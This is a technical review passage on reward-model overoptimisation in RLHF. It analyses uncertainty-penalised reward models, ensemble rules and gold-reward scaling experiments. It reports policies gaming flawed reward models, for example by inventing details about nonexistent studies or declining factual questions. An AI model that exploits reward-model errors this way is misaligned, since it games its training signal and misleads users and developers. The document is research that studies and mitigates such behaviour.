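Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, make the spread something the network learns to predict. Their model, PURM, has two outputs for each response, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and treats the reward as normally distributed. The probability of a preference is then the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over the rewards of both responses:

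P(A preferred to B) = E[sigmoid(z)], with z normal, mean μ(A) − μ(B) and variance σ(A)² + σ(B)²

This average has no simple formula, so training estimates it from random draws of z.

The network learns σ without target values for it, because the shape of the sigmoid makes the loss depend on σ. If A's mean reward is 2.2 higher than B's and both standard deviations are 1, the spread lowers the predicted chance that people prefer A from 90% to 84%, as it did with an uncertain discrepancy. This raises the training loss from 0.11 to 0.17 if the labeller chooses A, but lowers it from 2.3 to 1.8 if the labeller chooses B. Training therefore narrows the reward distributions of responses that the model ranks correctly and widens those of responses that it ranks wrongly.

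Contradictory labels guarantee some wrong rankings however good the model is, so σ mainly reflects label noise. PURM has one set of weights and no posterior over them, and on an unfamiliar response σ is itself a prediction outside the training data. Sun and colleagues report that their uncertainty measure rises on unfamiliar kinds of text, but the likelihood does not require this. A slant that all labellers share produces consistent labels and therefore a small σ, so PURM does not capture discrepancy.

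Preference labels also don't determine σ well. If people choose A over B 75% of the time, a mean reward difference of 1.1 with no spread fits that rate, but so does a difference of about 1.5 with a total variance of 2. Labels for that pair alone can't distinguish between the two, though comparisons with other responses can help.

Sun and colleagues do not use σ directly as the measure of uncertainty. They argue that a response with a wide distribution may still be clearly better or worse than the rest, and they measure how much its distribution overlaps with those of other responses. For two responses the overlap is

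√(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

which is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distant ones. The uncertainty of a response is its average overlap with responses sampled earlier in training, up to the latest million, and the penalty is 10 times that average.

Used as a penalty, this measure can increase the advantage of a response with an inflated score. Suppose the earlier responses all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A new response with the same distribution has an overlap of 1 and loses 10 points. One with a mean of 6 and the same standard deviation has an overlap of 0.01 and loses 0.1. If its high mean comes from an error that the policy has learned to exploit, the penalty has widened its lead from 6 points to nearly 16. The effect is weaker with real scores, which are more varied. Sun and colleagues found that the overlap worked better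 in training than σ did, so the measure may be useful in practice, but it is not a general defence against inflated scores.

### Bayesian non-negative reward modelling

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build the reward from a sum of factors:

r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

Here θ measures how strongly each factor is present in a particular response, and Φ is the factor's weight, which is the same for all responses. Both are non-negative and have Gamma priors that favour values near zero, so the model should explain each preference with few factors. The network outputs the parameters of a Weibull distribution, a flexible distribution over positive numbers, for each θ and Φ instead of a single value. Training maximises the likelihood of the human choices minus η times the KL divergence of these distributions from their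 priors.

The spread of θ represents ambiguity in a particular response, including the kind that leads to inconsistent labels. The spread of Φ represents uncertainty about which factors matter, and more data would reduce it. In principle, the method therefore accounts for both label noise and limited data.

The training objective makes it hard to interpret the spread of each response's θ as a posterior. A standard calculation of this kind would give the divergence for each θ a weight of 1. It would divide the divergence for Φ by the number of comparisons, which gives a weight of 1/40,000 in the smaller of the main training runs. Duan and colleagues set the weight, η, to 0.00001 for both divergences. That is reasonable for Φ, but it gives the prior on θ almost no influence, so training can narrow the distributions of θ with little penalty.

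Duan and colleagues rely mainly on sparsity to reduce discrepancy, since a factor whose weight shrinks to zero can no longer affect the reward. They do not describe subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. Sparsity may remove a shortcut that adds little to the prediction of labels, but one that does help predict them, such as the crowdworkers' liking for broken web links, would remain. The prior favours few factors but contains no information about which ones are spurious.

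For example, one factor they interpret responds most strongly to a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon, and also to some harmful instructions. GPT-5, which they used to describe the factors, labelled it a mishandling of safety and a sign of low quality. But its weight of 0.03 is among the 20 largest, and because no weight can be negative, the factor raises the reward of responses that activate it.

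### From a distribution to one reward

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling need a single number for each response. Coste and colleagues compare three ways of getting one from an ensemble: the mean of the members' scores, the minimum, and

mean − λ × variance

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose four members of the ensemble give a response a score of 1 and the fifth wrongly gives it 11, while all five give a rival response 2.5. The mean rule gives the first response 3 and chooses it. Coste and colleagues point out that averaging does not stop a policy from exploiting one faulty member. The minimum rule gives the first response 1 and chooses the rival. In general, the minimum is safe as long as at least one member does not overestimate the response. The third rule subtracts λ times the variance from the mean. The variance here is 16, so with λ = 0.5, the value that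 worked best in that paper's best-of-n experiments, the first response gets −5, far below any member's score.

Averaging is still useful, because it reduces errors that differ at random between members. It only ignores what the disagreement reveals.

A related rule subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the variance. This gives a lower confidence bound, which *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) traces to a 2020 paper by Jin and colleagues on reinforcement learning from fixed datasets. Yang and colleagues try both versions. The standard deviation has the advantage of scaling in proportion to the scores. Doubling every score quadruples a variance penalty, so λ has to change whenever the scale of the scores does.

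Yan and colleagues treat the head with the smallest standard deviation as the best single guide, and maximise a weighted average of its reward and the worst-case reward over all heads. They define the worst case as the head with the lowest average reward over everything the policy produces, which is less severe than taking the minimum for each response. For example, if one head scores two responses 3 and 1 and another scores them 1 and 3, each head averages 2, so the worst-case reward is 2, but the average of the minimums is 1.

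The arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores causes problems for every ensemble rule except the mean. Suppose one member scores A and B at 3 and 2, and another scores them at 13 and 14. The variances are 25 and 36, so B's penalty is 11λ larger than A's. Subtracting 10 from both of the second member's scores changes none of its predictions, but the variances become 0 and 1, and B's extra penalty falls to λ. The minimum also depends on the constant. Before the subtraction, it gives A and B scores of 3 and 2, both from the first member, so the second member's scores have no effect. As in inverse reward design, developers can fix this by subtracting, for each prompt, each member's average score for typical responses.

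### Why plain marginalisation rewards uncertainty

Hahami and colleagues derive all three of Coste and colleagues' rules from one formula. They begin with Korbak and colleagues' view that the KL-penalised optimum is a Bayesian update of the initial policy. If each response succeeds with probability exp(r/β), with all rewards shifted so that the highest possible one is 0, then conditioning the initial policy on success gives this optimum.

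If r is uncertain, the natural Bayesian step is to average the probability of success over its distribution. The resulting policy is the initial policy multiplied by E[exp(r/β)]. An ordinary reward would give the same policy if it were equal to

optimistic reward = β log E[exp(r/β)]

The exponential function is convex, so the optimistic reward equals the mean reward when the reward is certain and exceeds it when the reward is uncertain. Suppose β is 1, one response has a known reward of −3, and another is equally likely to have a reward of 0 or −10. The first succeeds with probability e⁻³, or about 5%, and the second with probability of about 50%. The second response therefore has a higher optimistic reward than the first, about −0.69 compared with −3, although its mean reward is lower, at −5.

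Conditioning on success favours responses with uncertain rewards, just as a survey of lottery winners finds only people who bought tickets. This result follows from the particular likelihood, not from Bayesian reasoning in general. If a developer instead maximises the expected reward minus the KL penalty, averaging over the same distribution, the objective uses the posterior mean reward, and uncertainty adds neither a bonus nor a penalty.

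Smith and Winkler's result shows that if the prior and the assumed noise are right, choosing by the posterior mean involves no expected overstatement, so pessimism needs a separate justification. The best argument for going below the mean is that the distribution itself may be wrong. Five networks trained on the same labels are a crude substitute for a posterior, and optimisation favours the responses they overrate. Yan and colleagues also conclude that scores that are too low do less harm over a long training run than scores that are too high. This is plausible, since a policy moves towards an overrated response and merely avoids an underrated one, but Shang and colleagues' analysis of training suggests an exception when the underrated response is the best available.

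### The pessimistic formula

Hahami and colleagues express the distrust as a game against an adversary. For each response, the adversary replaces the estimated distribution p with another distribution Q that makes the average reward as low as possible, but pays for moving away from p:

pessimistic reward = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q, p) }

For an ensemble, p gives each member i a probability pᵢ, such as one-tenth, and the adversary chooses new probabilities qᵢ that sum to 1. At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one member to another must not change the total, so rᵢ + β log(qᵢ/pᵢ) must be the same for every member. This gives

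qᵢ = pᵢ exp(−rᵢ/β) / C, where C = E[exp(−r/β)]

The adversary therefore moves probability towards the members with the lowest scores. Taking logarithms gives log(qᵢ/pᵢ) = −rᵢ/β − log C. Averaging this over Q and multiplying by β gives the cost, −E_Q[r] − β log C. When it is added to E_Q[r], the average rewards cancel and leave

pessimistic reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

This is the optimistic formula with two signs changed. It can never exceed the mean.

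The three rules follow from it. When β is very large, any change to p is too expensive and the result is the mean. When β approaches zero, changes are free, the adversary puts everything on the lowest member, and the result is the minimum. If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², then E[exp(−r/β)] = exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the formula becomes

μ − σ²/(2β)

which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). This version also solves the problem of scale. If a developer doubles the scores and β together, the penalty doubles with them and the policy stays the same.

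Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary as for the policy's KL penalty. They say this is a convenient default, since the two have different roles and need not be equal. It sensibly makes the reward more cautious when the policy is free to move further, but it can produce extreme values of λ. Some of Coste and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs used a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which the formula gives λ = 50.

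### An ensemble of ten

To compare the rules, Hahami and colleagues consider ten reward models, eight of which give a suspect response a high score while two flag it. Suppose the eight score it 3 and the two score it −1. The mean is 2.2 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.8² + 0.2 × 3.2² = 2.56. At β = 1 the exact formula gives

−log(0.8 × e⁻³ + 0.2 × e¹) = −log 0.583 = 0.54

The table compares this with the Gaussian shortcut, and shows how much probability the adversary puts on the two low scorers, who start with 20%:

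| β | Adversary's weight on the two | Exact formula | Gaussian shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36% | 1.90 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 93% | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | −0.60 | −2.92 |

The choice of rule can change which response ranks higher. Suppose all ten members give a rival response a score of 1. Under the mean rule, the suspect response ranks above the rival at any β. Under both formulas, it ranks above the rival at β = 5 but below it at β = 1. The optimistic formula would instead raise the suspect response's score to 2.78.

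At β = 0.25 the shortcut gives −2.92, although no member scores the response below −1. No weighted average of the ten scores could be that low, and the exact formula never goes below the lowest score. At β = 1 the shortcut gives too high a value, because it ignores that the disagreement comes from a few very low scores. Hahami and colleagues derive a series whose next term corrects for this skew. Adding that term improves the result at β = 5 to 1.90, but at β = 1 it gives −0.10, which is further from the exact value than the uncorrected result.

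Hahami and colleagues still recommend the shortcut as the default for small ensembles. With few members, the exact formula depends heavily on whether one of them gives a very low score, and on average its result is too high. The variance estimate is also uncertain, with a typical error of about 71% of the true value for five members. When β is small, a developer could at least keep the shortcut's result from falling below the lowest member's score.

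### What pessimism costs

Any such penalty also lowers the reward for responses that are good but unusual. Suppose an original answer has a mean score of 3.5 and a variance of 4, and a routine one has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.2. With β = 1, their pessimistic rewards are 1.5 and 1.9, so the routine answer scores higher even if people would much prefer the original one. This mistake can persist because, as the policy stops producing original answers, developers who label only its current responses get no comparisons that could show the value of original ones.

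Penalizing uncertainty too strongly can keep a policy from exploring. When Sun and colleagues raised their penalty weight from 10 to 50, the policy explored too little to learn a stable strategy. Yan and colleagues have a similar objection to optimizing only for the worst case, which they say tends to produce mediocre results everywhere and depends on an accurate set of possible rewards. If one reward model in an ensemble is bad, taking the minimum score means that any response it scores low gets a low reward, even if the other models score it highly.

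The KL penalty also discourages unusual responses, but it penalizes a response that the initial policy rarely produced even if the reward model was trained on thousands of similar examples written by people. An uncertainty penalty would not penalize that response, but it can penalize one that the initial policy produces often and the comparisons don't cover. This is the main reason to use an uncertainty penalty instead of just raising β.

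### The need for calibrated variances

The formula μ − σ²/(2β) assumes that the estimated variance is correct. If the true standard deviation is 2 and the ensemble's estimate is 1, the penalty is only a quarter of what it should be. A developer can compensate for a uniform error by increasing λ, and Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned λ may already do this in practice. No single λ can compensate if the variances are right for ordinary responses but too small for the ones that the policy learns to exploit. In the extreme case, all members overrate an invented reference by the same amount, so the variance is zero, and the mean, the minimum and the pessimistic formula all give the same inflated score.

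Hahami and colleagues recommend training on graded preferences, such as probabilities supplied by an AI judge, with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. They argue that the Bradley-Terry loss treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label. However, that difference is lost when a labeller records only a choice, so graded labels would help with either loss. The Bradley-Terry loss, which is logarithmic, also leads to correct probabilities if there are enough labels.

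More accurate preference probabilities would not guarantee more accurate variances. As the PURM example showed, a 75% preference is compatible with no spread or with a total variance of 2, and the two imply very different penalties. A direct test would check how often the true reward difference between two responses falls within the predicted range, which requires a more precise estimate of that difference than a single label can provide. If 100 people compare the same pair and split 75 to 25, the estimated difference is 1.1 with a standard error of 0.23, which is precise enough to check a predicted standard deviation of 1.

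## Measuring overoptimisation with a simulated human judge

To test whether an uncertainty penalty works, researchers have to measure what people think of the resulting policy. Collecting enough human labels is expensive because the effects are often small and researchers need to measure them at many points during optimisation. Most experiments therefore use a simulated judge, a large reward model whose scores count as the truth. This design comes from the 2022 study by Gao and colleagues.

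### The gold-reward design

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took their gold rewards from a reward model with 6 billion parameters that the company had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred, and set aside 10% for testing. They trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning with PPO. The gold model can score any response, so they could track both the gold and proxy rewards throughout. They set the initial policy's average reward to 0 and the standard deviation of the gold reward to 1.

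One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some of the answers that best-of-n sampling selected with a 12-million-parameter proxy:

| Samples | Selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rambling text about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
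| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold reward fluctuates for a single prompt and follows a smooth curve only when averaged over many prompts. On the riddle, the gold model scores "pothole" slightly above "sponge", the usual answer.

### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues describe the average gold reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

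best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted separately for each method. For best-of-n, the gold reward has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where its value is α²/(4β). α/(2β) is labelled as the maximum gold score in one of the paper's captions, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where its value is β times that distance.

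Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold reward then peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 and about 147 samples. It returns to zero at a divergence of 16, or about 24 million samples. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is 7.4 and returns to zero at 55.

They chose these formulas by trial and error. The second has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the initial policy, but the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed another parameter. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, a divergence of about 6. It then predicted the gold rewards well in a later experiment with up to 60,000 samples, a divergence of about 10. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which is the only one of the two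 rewards that a developer normally sees.

There is now a theoretical reason to expect the best-of-n formula near the initial policy. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, prove that for small divergences the gain in human-rated quality is approximately

A × √KL + B × KL

where A is √2 times the correlation between proxy scores and human ratings, times the standard deviation of the ratings. With a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.1 brings a gain of 0.22 before the second term. B is negative if, for example, quality levels off among the highest-scoring responses. They estimated A and B from human ratings of some summaries, translations and stories, and predicted the gains on other items better than with A alone. But they tested divergences only up to 0.1, and even best-of-2 sampling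 has a divergence of 0.19. The result explains how the curve starts, and says nothing about whether it later turns down.

### Proxy size, data and policy size

Larger proxies led to less overoptimisation. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Small changes in β greatly affect the peak. In the example above, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises the gold reward there from 1.36 to 1.79.

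More data also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below it, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them hardly raised the gold reward. Repeating the same data made almost no difference. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced this to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 reduced it to 0.655. Larger proxies did not seem to need much less data to pass the threshold, though Gao and colleagues say this contradicts other results within OpenAI and may be specific to their setup.

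They found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated the best-of-n experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that each proxy could reach grew linearly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6, and another 500-fold increase would raise it only to 4.3. Growth in proportion to log M fits the smallest proxy's results almost equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

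Aouad and colleagues explain why the amount of data limits the gain. Suppose the gold rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M normal draws lies at most √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. No policy can gain more than this from the labels, however far it moves from the initial policy. They conclude that the permitted KL divergence should grow with log M. In best-of-n sampling the divergence is roughly log n − 1, so ten times as many comparisons would justify at most about ten times as many samples.

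The theory predicts a ceiling on the gold reward but not a fall, because the proof assumes that the proxy is the exact posterior mean. Optimising harder against an exact posterior mean never lowers the average true reward, for the reason Smith and Winkler gave. The experiments do not test the advice about divergence, because Aouad and colleagues used the gold rewards to find the best number of samples for each proxy.

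Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, although they had expected it to exploit the proxy sooner. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, got a different result with language models that compare two stories and name the better one. When the judge reasoned before its verdict, gold ratings peaked around training step 130 for a policy with 8 billion parameters and around step 320 for one with 4 billion, while those of two smaller policies peaked near the end of the 460 steps. When the judge answered directly, larger policies reached higher gold ratings without this early decline. The two studies may not conflict, because these later peaks are given in training steps rather than divergence, and a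 larger policy could move further in each step.

### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n sampling before its gold reward peaked and then fell, so a safe divergence for one method can't be used to judge what is safe for the other. A policy can change in ways that increase its divergence without affecting either reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead of divergence, the two methods looked similar, though reinforcement learning had the higher peak.

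Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, policies had higher proxy rewards at the same divergence from the initial policy, but no higher gold rewards. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, like ending training early. They warn that this finding could depend heavily on the training settings.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with a KL penalty, and the gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing. It ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak, although 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. The researchers attribute the plateau to the penalty. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, the gold reward fell by 0.067, compared with at most 0.007 under two stronger penalties. These results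 are consistent with a curve in which gold reward rises and then falls, if the penalty holds the policy near the top.

Gao and colleagues also used their curve to estimate the benefit of replacing the reward model during training. If developers divide a total distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh labels before each one, the final gold reward rises by βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 4, the final gold reward is 1.2 with one reward model and 4 with four. The estimate assumes that distances add up and that every new reward model has the same α and β, neither of which they tested.

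### Direct alignment algorithms

Direct Preference Optimization and similar methods, called direct alignment algorithms, train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They still have an implicit reward, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio of a response's current probability to its initial one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such algorithms on human comparisons of summaries, using policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries to those in the dataset.

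For all three algorithms, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Policies with a weak KL constraint often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter policy deteriorated soonest. The IPO algorithm, which aims for a fixed margin between the two responses, was less prone to this decline, and the largest policy trained with it showed little or none. Penalising length changed the curve but did not prevent the fall.

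Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The rise and fall therefore also appears with a different judge and a different kind of training, but the data do not favour the logarithmic curve over the quadratic in d.

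Rafailov and colleagues explain the fall by pointing out that very different policies can fit the same comparisons equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, all equally likely at first, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. A policy that gives A and B 50% each fits perfectly, and so does one that gives them 5% each and puts 90% on C, which no labeller has seen. In a small artificial task, all three algorithms moved probability to sequences outside the data. With a separate reward model, the policy must still find a response that the model overrates. In these algorithms, the policy and the implicit reward are the same network, so an error in one is immediately an error in the other.

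### Other curve shapes in best-of-n sampling

The gold reward rises and then falls in some cases but not all. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues rank responses by their percentile on the proxy and examine how true quality varies with that percentile. Best-of-n sampling gives percentile u a weight of n × uⁿ⁻¹, which concentrates on the top as n grows. In their toy example, quality is highest at about the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. The average true reward therefore rises from 0.19 with one sample to 0.68 with 12 or 13, then falls to 0.27 with 100 and 0.03 with 1,000.

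Other relationships between percentile and quality produce other curves. If quality rises all the way up the ranking, drawing more samples always raises the average true reward, and if quality falls all the way, any selection lowers it. If quality falls and then rises near the top, the average drops at first and recovers as more samples are drawn. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the average can change direction only once. This is correct when quality changes direction at most once along the ranking, but if quality has several peaks, the average can have several too.

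Khalaf and colleagues looked for these shapes with small proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, with and without random errors in 25% of the labels. They scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. The usual rise and fall in gold reward was clearest with noisy labels and little data. In some runs the gold reward fell from the start. In others, which used proxies trained on 20,000 or 80,000 noisy comparisons, it fell or stayed flat over small and medium numbers of samples and then rose suddenly. They do not explain this late rise. An early decline therefore does not prove that more samples would lower the gold reward further, though stopping there is still the cautious choice for a developer.

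Their remedy is to use some true rewards to choose the strength of selection. The algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a set of responses with both proxy and true rewards, estimates quality at each percentile, and finds the point where stronger selection stops raising average quality. It can tune the number of samples in ordinary best-of-n, or the temperature in soft best-of-n, which picks response i with probability proportional to exp(λ × rᵢ). When λ is zero the choice is random, and when λ is very large the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. HedgeTune can also tune Best-of-Poisson, a variant they introduce that draws the number of samples at random. If the rewards are evenly spread, this variant's KL divergence is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same average proxy reward.

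One test used 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and reversed the proxy's ranking among its top responses. Even when this affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ improved the true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n from around 50 samples upwards. With the trained proxies, tuning λ reached the peak true reward and avoided most of the later fall. Where the proxy was harmful from the start, the best λ amounted to picking at random. Tuning finds how far to optimise against the proxy but doesn't correct its ranking, and ordinary best-of-n with fewer samples reaches much the same peak. In practice, the true rewards would have to come from people or a more expensive judge and cover the top percentiles, where errors matter most.

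### Can a reward model stand in for people?

A gold model gives researchers as many noise-free labels as they want. Khalaf and colleagues needed gold rewards for about 10 million responses, far more than people could have rated. Researchers can also compare two methods on identical labels, so a difference between them isn't due to one having better annotators.

However, a gold model is easier to imitate than people are. Its labels all come from a single score, so they never form cycles or vary with different people's tastes. In Gao and colleagues' study, the proxies also had the same architecture as the gold model. A reward model trained on human choices could have a larger or different discrepancy. Gao and colleagues add that the design leaves out any gap between labels and what people really want, such as when a robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

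The resulting bias could go in either direction. If the gold model and the proxy both score invented references too highly, the experiment counts those references as an improvement. But the gold model may also score an optimised policy's unusual responses inaccurately, because its training data did not include them. A fall in gold reward could then be partly due to scoring error.

Wang and colleagues averaged two gold models, built on Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to reduce the dependence on one model. The two agreed on 91% of 444 test pairs, and three judges from other model families agreed with the average on 85% to 87%. This agreement gives some support for using the average to score ordinary responses, although both gold models belong to the same series of reward models and none of the judges was human.

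They also found serious failures that the average gold reward did not reveal. They trained policies against two proxies that had the same accuracy and learned from the same pool of comparisons, then asked the policies about studies, laws and companies that do not exist. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training. Policies trained against the Llama proxy did so in only 17% and 30% of cases, but they failed to answer 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. The usual test prompts seldom contain such questions, so the gold reward on those prompts had only levelled off.

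The choice of gold model can also determine which method looks better. Raychev and colleagues trained a gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories to prefer the one with more upvotes. According to this judge, proxies that answered directly trained better policies than proxies that reasoned first in seven of eight settings, even though the reasoning proxies had agreed with the judge more often on a fixed test set. But the gold judge also answered directly and came from the same model family as the proxies. A different, larger judge from that family compared the best stories from two of the settings and preferred the direct-answer policies' stories in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is consistent with no difference. In one of these two settings, 94% of the stories the direct-answer policy produced when its gold score peaked began with the same line.

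## Experiments with uncertainty-aware reward models

Several research groups have trained uncertainty-aware reward models alongside ordinary ones and optimised a policy against each. The trials by Coste and colleagues (2023) and Yang and colleagues (2024) used a policy of only 1.4 billion parameters, so they are now mainly of historical interest, but they separate the possible causes of a gain better than most later work. Sun and colleagues (2025) tested PURM, their probabilistic reward model, at 8 billion parameters, and Duan and colleagues (2026) tested Bayesian non-negative reward modelling on policies of the same size. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares ensembles with methods that put no probability distribution on the reward.

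The table gives the designs, with model sizes in millions (M) or billions (B) of parameters:

| Trial | Reward models | Policy | Main judge | Strongest optimisation | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Five of 7M, 44M or 1.3B each | 1.4B | 7B reward model that also labelled the training data | Best of 12,500; PPO, mostly 3,000 steps | Single reward models |
| Yang and colleagues | 70M, alone or in ensembles | 1.4B | The same 7B reward model | Best of 12,500 | Single and averaged models |
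| Sun and colleagues | 8B | 3B | Reward model trained on the other half of the data | PPO, about 3,500 steps | Single model, two kinds of ensemble, data augmentation |
| Duan and colleagues | 2B and 8B | 2B and 8B | 7B reward model, then benchmarks | Best of 405; PPO on 20,000 prompts | Ordinary and modified reward models |
| Wang and colleagues | DeBERTa, base size | 0.5B | DeBERTa, large size | PPO and GRPO without a KL penalty | Ordinary training and six other methods |

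In the first two trials, the judge labelled the training comparisons itself, so these trials do not test protection against labels that differ systematically from what people want.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling allows a fair comparison between reward rules because the standard formula for KL divergence from the initial policy depends only on n. When two rules are each used to select from 1,000 responses, the formula gives the same divergence for both, so by this measure neither rule can do better just because its policy stayed closer to the initial one.

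Coste and colleagues drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, a divergence of about 8.4. Generating and scoring them took about 700 GPU-hours. Smaller values of n required no new samples. If a reward model ranks N stored responses from worst to best, the response at rank i is the best of a random group of n with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four responses and groups of two, the probabilities are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Weighting the gold rewards by these probabilities gives the expected gold reward for any n. At n = 12,500, all the weight falls on one response per prompt, so the end of the curve, where overoptimisation would show, is also its noisiest part.

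They trained each proxy on responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With clean labels, overoptimisation was hard to observe even at 12,500 samples. With noisy labels and reward models of 44 million parameters, gold reward fell for both ordinary models and the five-model mean when the number of samples was large, but it did not fall for the minimum or the variance-penalised rule. The body of the paper reports gains in final gold reward over the average single model of up to about 75% with noisy labels and 30% with clean ones.

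Those percentages depend on where the gold reward scale has its zero. Win rates, the share of prompts on which the ensemble's choice has the higher gold reward, are easier to interpret and more modest. Against single models trained on noisy labels, the ensemble's choice won on 57.8% of prompts using the mean, 58.3% using the minimum and 58.2% using the variance-penalised rule. Averaging explains nearly all of the advantage at 12,500 samples, and pessimism adds about half a percentage point. But the mean's curve had begun to fall, so pessimism might matter more with further samples.

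Averaging may help partly because single models vary in ways that ordinary tests miss. Among the five models trained on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimise, while others with lower losses did. A developer who picked the model with the lowest validation loss could therefore have picked one that was easier to exploit.

The advantage of ensembles did not shrink as the reward models grew. These are win rates against single reward models of the same size, all trained on noisy labels:

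| Reward models | Rule | Best of 12,500 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7M | Mean | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| 7M | Variance penalty | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 1.3B | Mean | 72.3% | 56.2% |
| 1.3B | Variance penalty | 73.8% | 63.1% |

Compared with using the mean alone, the penalty raises the win rate in best-of-n sampling by 3.6 points for the small models and 1.5 points for the large ones. In reinforcement learning, it raises the win rate by 8.2 and 6.9 points, respectively.

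Random label reversals are a test that favours ensembles. All five members were trained on the same reversed labels, but in different orders and from different starting weights, and they disagreed much more from the start than they did with clean labels. Averaging and a variance penalty can both use this disagreement, which a bias shared by all labellers would not have caused.

Yang and colleagues tested pessimism without averaging. They used the same policy, gold model and number of samples, and built their reward model on the same small network as the 44-million-parameter one above. Their Laplace approximation leaves a single model's score unchanged and only adds a variance, so any benefit must come from the penalty. Gold reward fell at large n without the penalty, and they report considerable benefits from adding it. Penalties based on the variance and on the standard deviation performed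 about equally well.

They also found that an averaged ensemble did much better than a single unpenalised model, and that adding the Laplace penalty to the ensemble improved it further. They plot these results for a range of penalty strengths but give no numerical effect sizes. Their ensemble baseline was the plain average, so the experiment does not show whether the Laplace variance detects anything that disagreement between members would miss. Their conclusion also mentions the highest gold reward in RLHF, but the results section covers only best-of-n sampling.

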